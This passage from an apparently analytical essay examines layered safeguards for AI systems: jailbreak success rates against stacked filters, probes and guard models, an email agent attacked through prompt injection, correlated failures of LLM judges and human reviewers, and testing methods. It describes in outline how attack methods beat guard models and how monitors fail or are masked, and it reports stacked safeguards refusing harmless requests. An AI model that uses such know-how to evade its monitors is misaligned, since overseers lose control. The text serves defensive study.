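| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the reminder | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One text filter and the voting wrapper | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attacks. Its best member alone let through 64.7%, and the predicted rate for the stack was 47.3%, so the stack delivered less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, so the second layer added cost but no measurable protection.

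Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to the way the safeguards interact, but luck probably explains much of it. The attack beat the undefended model on 74% of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict that two layers that do nothing lower the success rate from 74% to 67%. It also predicted 67% for the two probes, which blocked none of the prompts the program had prepared against them. A prediction built from separate runs overstates protection because it includes failures due to chance, and an attack that fails by chance may succeed the next time.

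The extra layers also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Without safeguards, it refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, it refused 60 with at least one of them. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. The stack also refused 398 harmless requests in another set of 400.

Attacks succeeded against the full stack only 2% of the time, almost entirely because of the guard model, but the guard model's strength depended on the kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second method, in which another language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its request. With a thirtieth of the original search budget, this method succeeded against the undefended model 22% of the time, compared with 74% for the first method. Against the guard model, however, it succeeded 19% of the time,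 compared with 3% for the first. An attacker who used both methods would have got past the guard model in 64 of 300 cases, or 21%. The 2% figure for the full stack came from the first method, so it may be much too low for an attacker who knows the second.

These are small, old models, and the study covered only single messages. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, no attack beat the full stack in 300 cases. Without the guard model, 6.3% succeeded, no better than the 5.3% for the best member alone. The method works poorly on strong defences because there are too few successes to compare. The results therefore don't show how a current commercial stack would do, but they are a good reason to attack the assembled stack before trusting a figure calculated from its parts.

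### Layers that act on the attacker

The attack program could try hundreds of times because nothing in the experiment detected or stopped it. A filter that checks each attempt separately leaves the attacker free to try again. Defence in depth against a persistent attacker has to include layers that respond to the whole series of attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the owner notices a proportion d of the failed ones. The first time the owner notices an attempt, the attacker loses access for good. Even with unlimited patience, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

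q / (q + (1 − q)·d)

| Failed attempts noticed | One layer, q = 1% | Two independent layers, q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.02% |

Both stacks eventually fail if there is no detection. Even modest detection makes the second filter valuable again, because the attacker needs more attempts and each one risks discovery.

**Detecting attempts** requires a record of what the filters blocked, a way to connect attempts from the same source, a person or program that acts on the record, and tolerance for false alarms. The email agent's judge misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. If the owner cuts off a sender after one blocked action, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding before the cutoff. But an honest customer whose emails lead to 100 actions a month has a 39% chance of being cut off in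 a given month. If the owner waits for three blocks, the customer's risk falls to 1.4% and the attacker's chance rises to 27%.

Detection also fails if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone who knows which open-weight model and filters a company uses can run a private copy, test attacks on it for weeks, and send the company only the attempt that worked. Random misses give some protection because an attempt that worked on the copy may fail on the real system, but an attempt that exploits a fixed blind spot will work on both.

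**Limiting attempts** works only if attackers can't easily get new identities. Five attempts per account against a layer that misses 1% give an attacker a 4.9% chance of getting through, but 100 free accounts raise it to 99.3%. A developer can instead restrict who may try. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply through verification programmes to use Mythos. Verification protects Mythos, the less restricted version, only if the checks are sound and approved customers keep outsiders from using their accounts.

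A limit on each sender or inbox does little against an attacker who makes one attempt on each of many targets. Anthropic gives the example of the same malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Each owner sees one odd message, and only a provider that can compare messages across customers could detect the attack.

**Raising costs** deters attackers who want a profit. If each attempt costs $1, a success costs $100 on average against one layer that misses 1% of attempts, and $10,000 against two independent layers that each miss 1%. A thief would then lose money by stealing invoices worth $5,000. This works only if the attacker has to pay again for every target, as with the 13 separate passwords. If a $10,000 discovery works on a thousand inboxes, the thief pays only $10 per inbox. Costs also matter less to an attacker who isn't after money, such as a hostile government.

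**Delaying an attack** helps only if someone uses the time to respond, as with the fence and the vault. The agent could wait an hour before sending any attachment to a new recipient, but the invoices will still go out unless an alarm alerts someone who can check the message within that hour.

The damage from a successful attack also depends on how quickly the owner closes the gap. If an attacker uses the gap 20 times a day, an owner who closes it after one day suffers 20 thefts, and one who takes a month suffers 600. The owner first has to learn that something got through, for instance from the program that searches sent mail for invoice numbers. The repair then has to fix the weakness itself, because if it blocks only the wording of the last attack, the attacker can try another.

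## How layers can hide or cause failures

A layer can fail without any attack, and its owner may not notice because the other layers still prevent harm. Suppose an update changes the format of the judge's answers, and the email agent's software treats any answer it can't read as approval. The judge no longer stops any messages, but the human reviewer still rejects most of the harmful ones, so the invoices don't leak and nobody has a reason to check the judge.

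### Failures that a later layer covers up

On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet with 172 people on board was flying from Miami to Nassau when the oil pressure fell in one of its three engines. The crew shut the engine down and turned back. The other two engines then stopped within about five minutes of each other. The plane glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed at Miami.

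The oil had leaked out because mechanics had refitted a small part on all three engines without its rubber seals. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter from the US accident investigators, Eastern had recorded 12 incidents of oil loss in this type of engine over the previous 20 months. In eight, the crew had to shut down an engine, and three of those were caused by missing seals. None of the incidents became a disaster because the planes had other engines. The airline disciplined or retrained the mechanic each time, and the government's inspector treated every case as isolated.

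In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) calls a fault that lies dormant in this way a *latent failure*. It does no damage until it combines with something else, such as an operator's mistake or unusual weather. Reason thought that the elaborate defences in depth that protect plants so well against single faults also make a system "opaque to those who control it". He cites an analysis of 180 reports from nuclear plants, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the others came from maintenance or managers' decisions.

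*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen took part in the same debates in the 1980s. He called the problem the "fallacy of defence in depth". A system with several defences doesn't visibly react to one fault, so the fault stays, and the longer it stays, the more likely it is to coincide with others. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) repeats a contrast with driving in Paris, where a mistake is obvious at once.

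A better backup can hide a failure for longer. Suppose a first layer stops every harmful case while it works, but breaks without warning once every ten years on average. One harmful case arrives each month, and the owner discovers the break only when a case also gets past the backup.

- If the second layer misses 10% of cases, the first stays broken for about ten months, and harm occurs about once every 11 years.
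- If the second layer misses 1%, the first stays broken for more than eight years, and harm occurs about once every 18 years.

Making the second layer ten times better has made harm only 1.7 times rarer.

An early layer can also hide a broken later one. If the judge stops nearly every harmful message, the reviewer may go for weeks without one to reject, and the owner won't know whether the reviewer still reads the messages that get through.

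Reason admitted that the idea of latent failures was not yet a workable theory and that its terms were "unacceptably vague". After an accident, investigators can always find some earlier decision to blame. He thought the idea would be useful only if people could identify latent failures before an accident, which they can do when a layer has stopped working.

### Test intervals

Regular tests limit how long a break can stay hidden. Suppose a layer breaks at rate λ, nothing reveals the break, and the owner tests the layer every T years and repairs it at once if necessary. The chance of a break between two tests is about λT. The break is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so it lasts for half the interval on average. The layer is therefore out of action for a proportion of the time equal to about

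λT / 2

Suppose the program that searches sent mail for invoice numbers breaks once every ten years on average. With a yearly test, λT is 0.1, and the program is broken about 5% of the time. A monthly test cuts that to about 0.4%, although the program breaks just as often.

The formula works only while λT is small and the test finds every break. If one break in ten is of a kind the test cannot detect, those breaks accumulate, and after ten years there is nearly a 10% chance that the program has at least one.

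Backups that are rarely used need testing the most. Downer describes a rudder control on the Boeing 737 with two slides, one of which did most of the work while the other was a backup. In 1995, the US aviation regulator criticised the design because the backup slide could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

With two layers, the dates of the tests matter as well as their frequency. Suppose the owner adds a second program that also breaks once every ten years, independently of the first. Each is out of action 5% of the time. Depending on the test schedule, the share of time that both are out of action is higher or lower than the 0.25% found by multiplying the two figures.

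| When the owner tests the two programs | Formula | Both out of action |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day each year | (λT)² / 3 | 0.33% |
| Six months apart | 5(λT)² / 24 | 0.21% |

Each program is most likely to be broken just before its test. Testing both on the same day makes their worst periods coincide, which has the same effect on the pair as two layers being likely to fail on the same cases. Moving one test by six months reduces the risk that both are broken at once by more than a third, at no cost.

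Servicing both layers together is more dangerous, because the service itself can break them. Suppose a technician has a 1% chance of leaving a program switched off, and nobody notices until the next test. If a different technician services each program and their mistakes are independent, both programs will be left off 0.01% of the time. If one technician services both and always repeats the mistake, both will be left off 1% of the time, which is three times as often as random breaks disable both under same-day testing.

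Eastern's engines had this problem because the same people had worked on all three. Downer reports that airlines flying twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

### When people know that someone else will check

People can weaken one layer by relying on another. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, and researchers have tested whether the second check helps.

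In a simulation trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines that contained planted errors. Each nurse worked under two conditions in random order, one with a single nurse checking the medicine and the other with two nurses checking it separately. The last column of the table shows how many errors a pair would have missed if the two checks had been independent and each as good as a check by one nurse.

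| Nurses | Errors missed by one nurse | Errors missed by two | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% |

The second check helped overall, but pairs missed about twice as many errors as independent checkers would have. Experienced nurses' checks were fairly close to independent. For less experienced nurses, the second check had no detectable benefit in the trial, and the apparent rise in the number of errors they missed may be due to chance.

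Some errors are hard for anyone to spot, which would explain part of the shortfall, but the trial also found that people made less effort. Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, though the only difference in the job was knowing that a colleague would check next. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article against mandatory double checks, calls this "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

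Other results favour a second check. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, reported that pairs of nurses identified more errors than single nurses in a simulation, although many errors went undetected. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses for prescriptions that had a double check. That study was observational, so the double-checked prescriptions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

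In practice, double checks are often not independent, even when the rules require it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 (1%) received an independent one. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer.

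These mandatory checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but those nurses may have been more careful in general or known which doses needed a second look. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

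A second check can fail even when it covers the step containing the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not recognise the mistake.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* also cites an evaluation, covering 40 months and 4,417 children, in which errors and deaths in hospital did not rise after mandatory double checks of high-risk medicines ended. If most of the old checks were primed, ending them may have removed little protection. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors, but only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished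 independent checks from primed ones. The evidence is therefore much stronger against the way hospitals usually double-check than against independent checking.

People who review an AI agent's actions can also stop paying attention, as the tired users of Claude Code's manual mode did. They may have been bored, rather than relaxed because they knew of another check. Downer notes that watching a stable system for very rare failures demands an unrealistic tolerance of boredom.

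Adding a judge makes the reviewer's job even duller. In the earlier example, 20 of the agent's 10,000 monthly actions were harmful, so a person who reviewed them all would see about one harmful action in every 500. If the judge first blocks 68 actions, only 2 of the remaining 9,932 are harmful, or about one in 5,000. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.98% of the time.

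It is easy to create a primed check by accident here, because a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict on the approval screen may just confirm it. The owner can hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided, but this withholds information that might help. Shared attention does sometimes work. Reason describes air traffic controllers who gather silently around a colleague with unusually many aircraft on the screen and point at any danger they see. They know who needs help and when, whereas the second nurse on a routine round has no reason to expect an error.

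### Faults that an extra layer brings with it

A layer can also cause the kind of accident its designers wanted to prevent. In 1959, the builders of Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, installed pieces of zirconium beneath the core to limit the damage if the reactor lost all its coolant. One piece broke off. When operators raised the power on 5 October 1966, the loose piece was blocking 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies (Touran, 2022). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted.

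Eastern's accident also began with a safety measure. A magnetic plug collects metal particles from the oil, and mechanics regularly remove it to check for them because they are an early sign of engine trouble. This was the part that Eastern's mechanics refitted without seals.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His three reasons apply to many kinds of backup. An added component can disable all the others. People may "shirk" because they expect others to do the work. They may also take more risks because they feel safer, which Sagan called overcompensation.

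Aircraft engines show how the first problem limits the number of useful backups. Downer imagines an engine that fails on one flight in ten. One in ten of these failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. After any other failure, the plane can keep flying if at least one engine still works. The following figures are based on these assumptions.

| Engines | All fail, none explodes | At least one explodes | Plane lost |
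|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine is well worth having, but the third and fourth add more danger than they remove. Boeing applied the same reasoning to far more reliable engines when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would be with more.

The effect of shirking depends on how much guards relax, which nobody has measured. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, compared Sagan's assumption with milder ones. In each case, one guard working alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Sagan assumed that each additional guard lowers every guard's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered that chance by 15% or 5% of its current value for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

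| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards would be useless under Sagan's assumption but nearly perfect under Bunn's mildest one. Bunn doubted that guards would become useless at such small numbers, since many sites employ far more. A larger force also makes new precautions possible, such as a rule that nobody does a critical job alone. Bunn recommended settling the question with mock attacks on real sites, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

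Sagan's main example of overcompensation was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would seal the joint if the first leaked. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the first ring. The cold affected both rings, but Sagan says that four senior managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second one (quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

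Other writers blame the launch on pressure to meet the schedule, or on NASA's habit of accepting risks that had not yet caused an accident. These explanations are compatible with Sagan's, because managers under pressure will welcome a reason to feel safe. An email agent's owner could make the same mistake by adding a second judge and then giving the agent access to a bank account. If both judges misread the same message, the owner is worse off than before the change.

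People also disable layers that get in their way. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds this to Sagan's list as the problem of the dedicated worker, who props open a locked door to get the job done. Reason notes that the test plan at Chernobyl required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and that they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences to keep the test going. Each additional filter that stops harmless actions gives the email agent's owner another reason to turn the filters off.

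### What separation can fix

Sagan warns about the risks of redundancy, but Bunn points out that his argument doesn't show that adding guards would be a mistake. Engineers can prevent many of the failures Sagan describes by keeping the layers separate.

The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and power sources. But when the tail engine of one DC-10 exploded in July 1989, fragments cut all three systems, and the pilots lost normal control. Separate pumps could not help because one explosion could reach all the lines. The American regulator requires engines to be separated on the wing and to have casings strong enough to contain broken fan blades. These measures reduce the risk in the second column of the engine example, which grows with every engine.

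Experience with aircraft suggests that separation works. Downer, who is critical of reliability calculations, accepts that airliners generally prove as safe as regulators predict. But he credits much of this to long experience with similar designs, so the safety record doesn't show how much separation contributes. Eastern's engines hid the problem with the seals, but they also kept the earlier incidents from becoming crashes.

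For the email agent, separation means that a crash in the judge should not stop the program that searches sent mail, and that the two should not share a password or an administrator's account. An extra judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written. An attacker who takes control of a judge that can only answer "allow" or "block" can defeat that one check, but if the judge can also open the owner's files, the attacker gains a new way to do harm.

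### Counting late catches as failures

The remedy for masking is to record each catch by a later layer as a failure of the earlier one, even though no harm followed, and to repair the earlier layer. In the example of the layer that breaks every ten years, suppose the owner investigates the first catch after each break. Harm then occurs only if the second layer misses the first case that reaches it.

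| Second layer misses | Repair only after harm | Repair after the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Harm every 11 years | Harm every 100 years |
| 1% | Harm every 18 years | Harm every 1,000 years |

With prompt repairs, a second layer that is ten times better makes harm ten times rarer, as the owner would have expected.

For the email agent, the log should record the judge's decision on every message the reviewer rejects. A judge that misses 10% of harmful actions will let through about 2 of the 20 it checks in a month, so one catch by the reviewer doesn't prove that the judge is broken. But that judge would let through six or more in only about 1% of months, so six catches in a month should prompt an investigation. Someone should also read the individual cases, since several misses may have the same cause.

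Eastern and its regulator had records of this kind but drew the wrong lesson from them. Reason distinguishes organisations that repair the particular fault from those that reform the system that produced it. After the first four incidents, the regulator made Eastern revise the instructions for changing the magnetic plug. Eight more incidents followed, and the inspector did not know whether anyone had watched a mechanic follow the new procedure. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* blamed supervisors and management as well as the mechanics. In its letter, the board recommended that inspectors receive information on failure trends and report regularly on whether their corrections had worked.

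Catches by later layers do not reveal every failure. If every layer misses a case, there is no catch to record, and if the last layer breaks, there may be no later layer to reveal the fault. Each layer therefore needs an alarm for its own failure. Brooker (2019), an engineer who builds replicated computer systems, says that a system with spare components must reliably detect which of them are healthy.

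The email agent's owner could set up several such alarms. If the judge gives no answer, or one that the software can't read, the agent should stop and alert the owner. Each day, the owner could send the judge a harmless test action that looks harmful, so that a break the test can detect would stay hidden for hours rather than months. The log should record which model answered, since a provider can switch versions without any obvious sign. The owner could also track the number of blocks, because a judge that normally blocks 68 actions a month would go three days without blocking anything only about once in 900 such periods.

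Alarms can also fail, and if every alarm needed another to monitor it, the chain would never end. Downer quotes a report to the American regulator, according to which some of the mechanisms for managing backups "just have to work correctly". These mechanisms should therefore be as simple as possible. An alarm that sends the owner a short message every morning when all is well has an advantage over one that reports only faults, because the owner can notice when the messages stop.

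## Testing a stack and deciding how much to rely on it

The owner of the email agent can't use its ordinary logs to work out how often the judge and the reviewer would miss the same message. In normal use, the reviewer never sees a message that the judge has blocked, so nobody learns whether the reviewer would have caught it. To find out, the owner has to run a separate test in which every layer checks every case.

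### Running every layer on the same cases

1. Collect harmful cases for one path, and harmless ones to measure false alarms.
2. Run the agent on them with every safeguard off, in a copy where it can do no damage.
3. Show each case to every layer, even if another layer has already blocked it, and record each verdict.
4. Count the joint misses.
5. Remove one layer at a time and count what gets through.
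6. Attack the assembled system.

Suppose the owner tests the judge and the reviewer on 200 harmful messages.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge catches** | 159 | 21 |
| **Judge misses** | 11 | 9 |

The judge missed 20 messages and the reviewer missed 30. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 3, but both missed 9, which gives a φ of 0.28. Based on the table, removing the reviewer would let 20 messages through instead of 9, and removing the judge would let 30 through.

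This prediction works only if the layers don't affect each other. If the reviewer normally sees the judge's verdict, or one layer rewrites a message before the next reads it, the owner has to switch the layer off and run the test again. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* treats the same safeguards in a different order as a different system. The full stack it tested refused harmless requests that no safeguard had refused on its own, so counting false alarms layer by layer would have missed them.

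Running the model without safeguards shows how much the safeguards contribute. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent plain harmful requests to a model, it gave harmful answers to 7% of them, both with no safeguards and behind either of two text filters. Without the run that had no safeguards, a tester might wrongly conclude that each filter stops 93% of such requests.

One pair of baseline runs is not enough, because an attack program's success depends partly on luck. On the study's second model, two runs without safeguards had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards had a higher one. But a third run's correlations with the first two were only 0.24 and 0.17, so the baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion about the safeguard pairs.

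Several details of a test can distort the verdicts.

- **The scorer may fail.** The AI grader in the same study refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader found that 167 of the 240 were harmful. Counting refusals to judge as safe answers would have understated the attacks' success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.
- **The cases may give away the answer.** Yang tested a DeepSeek judge with and without the written description of each action. On the collection about cloud services, it failed to stop 7 of 87 harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them.
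- **The test may differ from real use.** When Yang's Claude judges saw actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 10% and 16% of their verdicts changed.

### Removing one layer at a time

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and a plan for testing it by disabling each layer in turn. In a simulation, four of the layers together flagged 72.9% of 716 attacks.

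| Layer | Attacks that only this layer flagged | Attacks flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of known attacks | 1.1% | 71.8% |
| Filter for the meaning of messages | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| Running risk score for the conversation | 0.3% | 72.6% |
| Detector of unusual conversations | 0.1% | 72.8% |

Three of the four layers look almost worthless here, but most of the attacks were single messages, and the risk score is meant for long conversations. In 40 conversations that escalated gradually towards a harmful request, the risk score flagged all 40 and the meaning filter only 30. Removing the meaning filter would have let none of those attacks through. An owner should therefore count what each layer adds for each type of attack. (The simulation also assumed some dependence between the two layers, by slowing the rise of the risk score whenever the meaning filter saw little wrong.)

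Removing one layer at a time can also mislead an owner whose layers duplicate each other. If two filters catch the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses all the protection they provide. The owner should repeat the test after each removal. Patil's plan includes testing every pair of layers, which would reveal duplicates.

The same method shows how many false alarms a layer adds. The detector of unusual conversations flagged one attack, out of 716, that every other layer missed. It also flagged about 16 of 720 harmless conversations, nearly all of which the other layers did not flag.

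The simulated system flagged 72.9% of attacks but would have blocked only 29.3%. It would have passed the other 43.6% to deeper layers that Patil did not simulate. When comparing the design with other products, Patil lists its detection rate as 72.9% and its false-alarm rate as 2.9%, but these figures describe different settings. A system that flags 72.9% of attacks also flags 13.8% of harmless conversations. The 2.9% rate applies only to blocking, which stops 29.3% of attacks.

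### How much evidence a small number needs

A test with no joint misses does not show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

3 / n

One joint miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Joint miss rate to be shown | Trials needed with no joint miss | Trials needed with one joint miss |
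|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

In one of Yang's three collections, the rule layer and each judge had no joint misses in 129 harmful actions, which supports a claim that their joint miss rate is no more than about 2.3%. But the rule layer missed only 8 of those actions, so only those 8 tested how well a judge backs it up. Each judge caught all 8, which is compatible with a judge that misses up to 31% of what the rule layer lets through.

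An owner can get more from a limited testing budget by running the cheap layer, here a judge, on many cases and giving only its misses to the expensive layer, a human reviewer. Showing that the reviewer catches at least 95% of the judge's misses takes about 60 of those misses, and the reviewer must catch all of them. If the judge misses one harmful message in ten, finding 60 misses takes about 600 harmful messages, but the reviewer reads only 60. The owner can then estimate the joint miss rate by multiplying the judge's miss rate by the reviewer's miss rate on the judge's misses. This doesn't assume that the two layers fail independently, as multiplying their overall miss rates would.

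The trials also have to be independent. A program could turn 300 attacks into 30,000 test emails by changing names and amounts. If all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials and supports a claim of 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

Even a large test measures performance only on the kinds of cases it contains. The rule layer and judge pairs that had no joint misses in 129 actions had between 1 and 7 (1.1% to 8.0%) in the 87 actions of Yang's cloud collection, if an escalation counts as a miss. The upper figure is more than three times the bound from the first collection. That bound was correct for cases like those in the first collection, but the cloud cases were different. Patil's meaning filter and the controls used with it flagged 70% of the jailbreak requests Patil wrote for the test, but only 47% of those from a public benchmark.

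Littlewood and Rushby think testing can give strong evidence for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 under two conditions. Test cases must occur in the same proportions as in real use, and the tester must be able to reliably tell whether the system acted correctly. A reactor's engineers can come close to meeting both conditions. The email agent's owner can't meet the first when attackers choose the cases, and often can't fully meet the second because people disagree about which actions are harmful.

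The upper bound on the miss rate is more useful than the observed rate for deciding what to let the agent do. In the owner's test, 9 of 200 messages (4.5%) got past both layers, but the true rate could be about 8%. If the agent proposes 20 harmful messages a month, the owner should plan for an average of up to 1.6 leaks a month instead of 0.9. Both figures are probably too high for invoices, so the owner shouldn't rely on these two layers alone to protect them.

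### Giving credit without enough data

Owners often know each layer's miss rate but have not tested the layers together. They can estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates, using only the better layer's rate, or choosing a value in between. They can also set a floor and reject any claimed rate below it. Results from two of Yang's judges can be used to check these rules. Counting escalations as catches, Claude Haiku missed 59 of 560 harmful actions and Claude Sonnet missed 95. Both missed the same 43 actions.

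| Rule | Estimated joint miss rate | Estimated joint misses, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two miss rates | 1.8% | 10 |
| Multiply, then add 0.00001 for common faults | 1.8% | 10 |
| Halfway from independence to the better layer | 4.3% | 24 |
| Halfway from independence to the worse layer | 5.5% | 31 |
| Count only the better layer | 10.5% | 59 |
| **Measured** | **7.7%** | **43** |

Counting only the better layer is the one method here that didn't underestimate the risk. It can't do so if either layer can stop an action and the better layer's miss rate is right, because the two layers can't both miss more actions than the better one misses. But it can be far too cautious. Only 9 actions got past both the rule layer and Haiku, while this method would again predict 59 and multiplying the miss rates would have predicted 8.

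The "halfway" estimates come from a formula that Patil uses to allow for correlated layers:

(product of the miss rates)^(1−ρ) × (one layer's miss rate)^ρ

Here ρ (rho) runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete correlation, and "halfway" means a ρ of 0.5. Patil uses the worst layer's miss rate in the second factor, which can't be right when ρ is 1. The formula then gives 95 actions missed by both Haiku and Sonnet, although Haiku missed only 59. The correct limit is the better layer's miss rate. Patil's table of results for different values of ρ also doesn't follow from the formula.

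Choosing ρ is the harder problem. ρ is not the same as φ, although both measure correlation. The φ for Haiku and Sonnet is 0.51, but using 0.51 as ρ gives a joint miss rate of 4.4%, even with the better layer as the limit. Matching the measured 7.7% takes a ρ of 0.82, which the owner could choose only by already knowing the joint miss rate. Patil calls the formula a heuristic and says that testers need to measure how the layers' failures are related. Until they do, an owner could try several values of ρ to see whether the decision changes. A beta factor taken from similar equipment can also be wrong if the equipment is not similar enough.

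The added 0.00001 comes from a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability that an assessor will accept, however strong the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that British assessors commonly set a limit of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system. For common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems, the recommended limit was 0.00001. The limit allows for doubts that no test of the separate layers can remove, such as whether the safety requirements contain a mistake.

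A claim limit matters when the layers are very reliable. If two layers each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, multiplying their failure rates gives 1 in 100 million, which would take 300 million trials to confirm. With the nuclear allowance for common faults, the owner can claim only about 1 in 100,000. For Haiku and Sonnet, the allowance makes no visible difference. They had 33 more joint misses than multiplication predicts, or 5.9% of the harmful actions, and an allowance large enough to cover these would be almost 6,000 times the nuclear one. Littlewood and Rushby designed their formula for pairs in which one layer may be perfect, so this result doesn't count against it, but an AI developer can't rely on the nuclear figure to account for correlated judges.

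### Checking for gaps without probabilities

A stack can also be missing a control that nobody thought to test for. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes how to find such gaps using diagrams called objective trees. Each tree starts with one of the five levels of defence and branches downwards.

1. **Objective:** what the level has to achieve, and which barriers it protects.
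2. **Safety functions:** what has to keep working, such as preventing a sudden rise in the reactor's power.
3. **Challenges:** what could interfere with a function, such as a change that speeds up the chain reaction.
4. **Mechanisms:** how this could happen, for instance if the rods that slow the reaction pull out by mistake.
5. **Provisions:** what prevents the mechanism or limits its effects, such as a limit on how fast the rods can move, a monitor of their position, and a fast shutdown system.

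The assessor then works upwards from the provisions. For each one, the assessor checks whether the plant has it, how well the plant has implemented it, and whether it needs another provision alongside it. If a provision is missing, the assessor considers whether that leaves a weakness. The assessor then judges whether the remaining provisions prevent the mechanism, and finally whether the challenge can still affect the safety function. A plant doesn't need every provision in the tree, because some can replace others, but leaving one out requires justification.

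For the email agent, a small version of the method might look like this.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Provision | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a bad proposal | A stranger's email tells the agent to send the invoices | No access to invoices while it reads strangers' mail | No |
| Stop the message | The judge misreads the proposal | Human reviewer | Yes |
| Detect the leak | Nobody notices the sent message | Program that searches sent mail | Only proposed |
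| Limit the harm | The stranger uses the invoices to impersonate the owner | A plan for warning customers | No |

The table shows that nothing prevents the bad proposal and that nobody has planned for a leak. An owner who counted only the two layers that check messages might feel safe despite these gaps.

The IAEA provides 62 trees built around 53 safety principles, 44 of which apply to more than one level of defence. Component quality, for example, affects the first four levels. The IAEA concludes that the levels cannot be fully independent, because they can face the same hazards, share some equipment and depend on people. Assessors can use the trees to identify the shared principles and investigate them further.

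The method doesn't estimate how well a provision works, rank provisions or define how much is enough. It also doesn't account for the complexity and new ways to fail that an added provision brings, so it is much better for finding reasons to add a layer than reasons to remove one. A removal test can correct for this. A tree can't help users guard against a mechanism that nobody listed, although the IAEA encourages them to add mechanisms of their own. The IAEA calls the method the only known practical way to check a plant's defence in depth comprehensively, but expects users to combine it with other safety analysis.

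### What AI developers report

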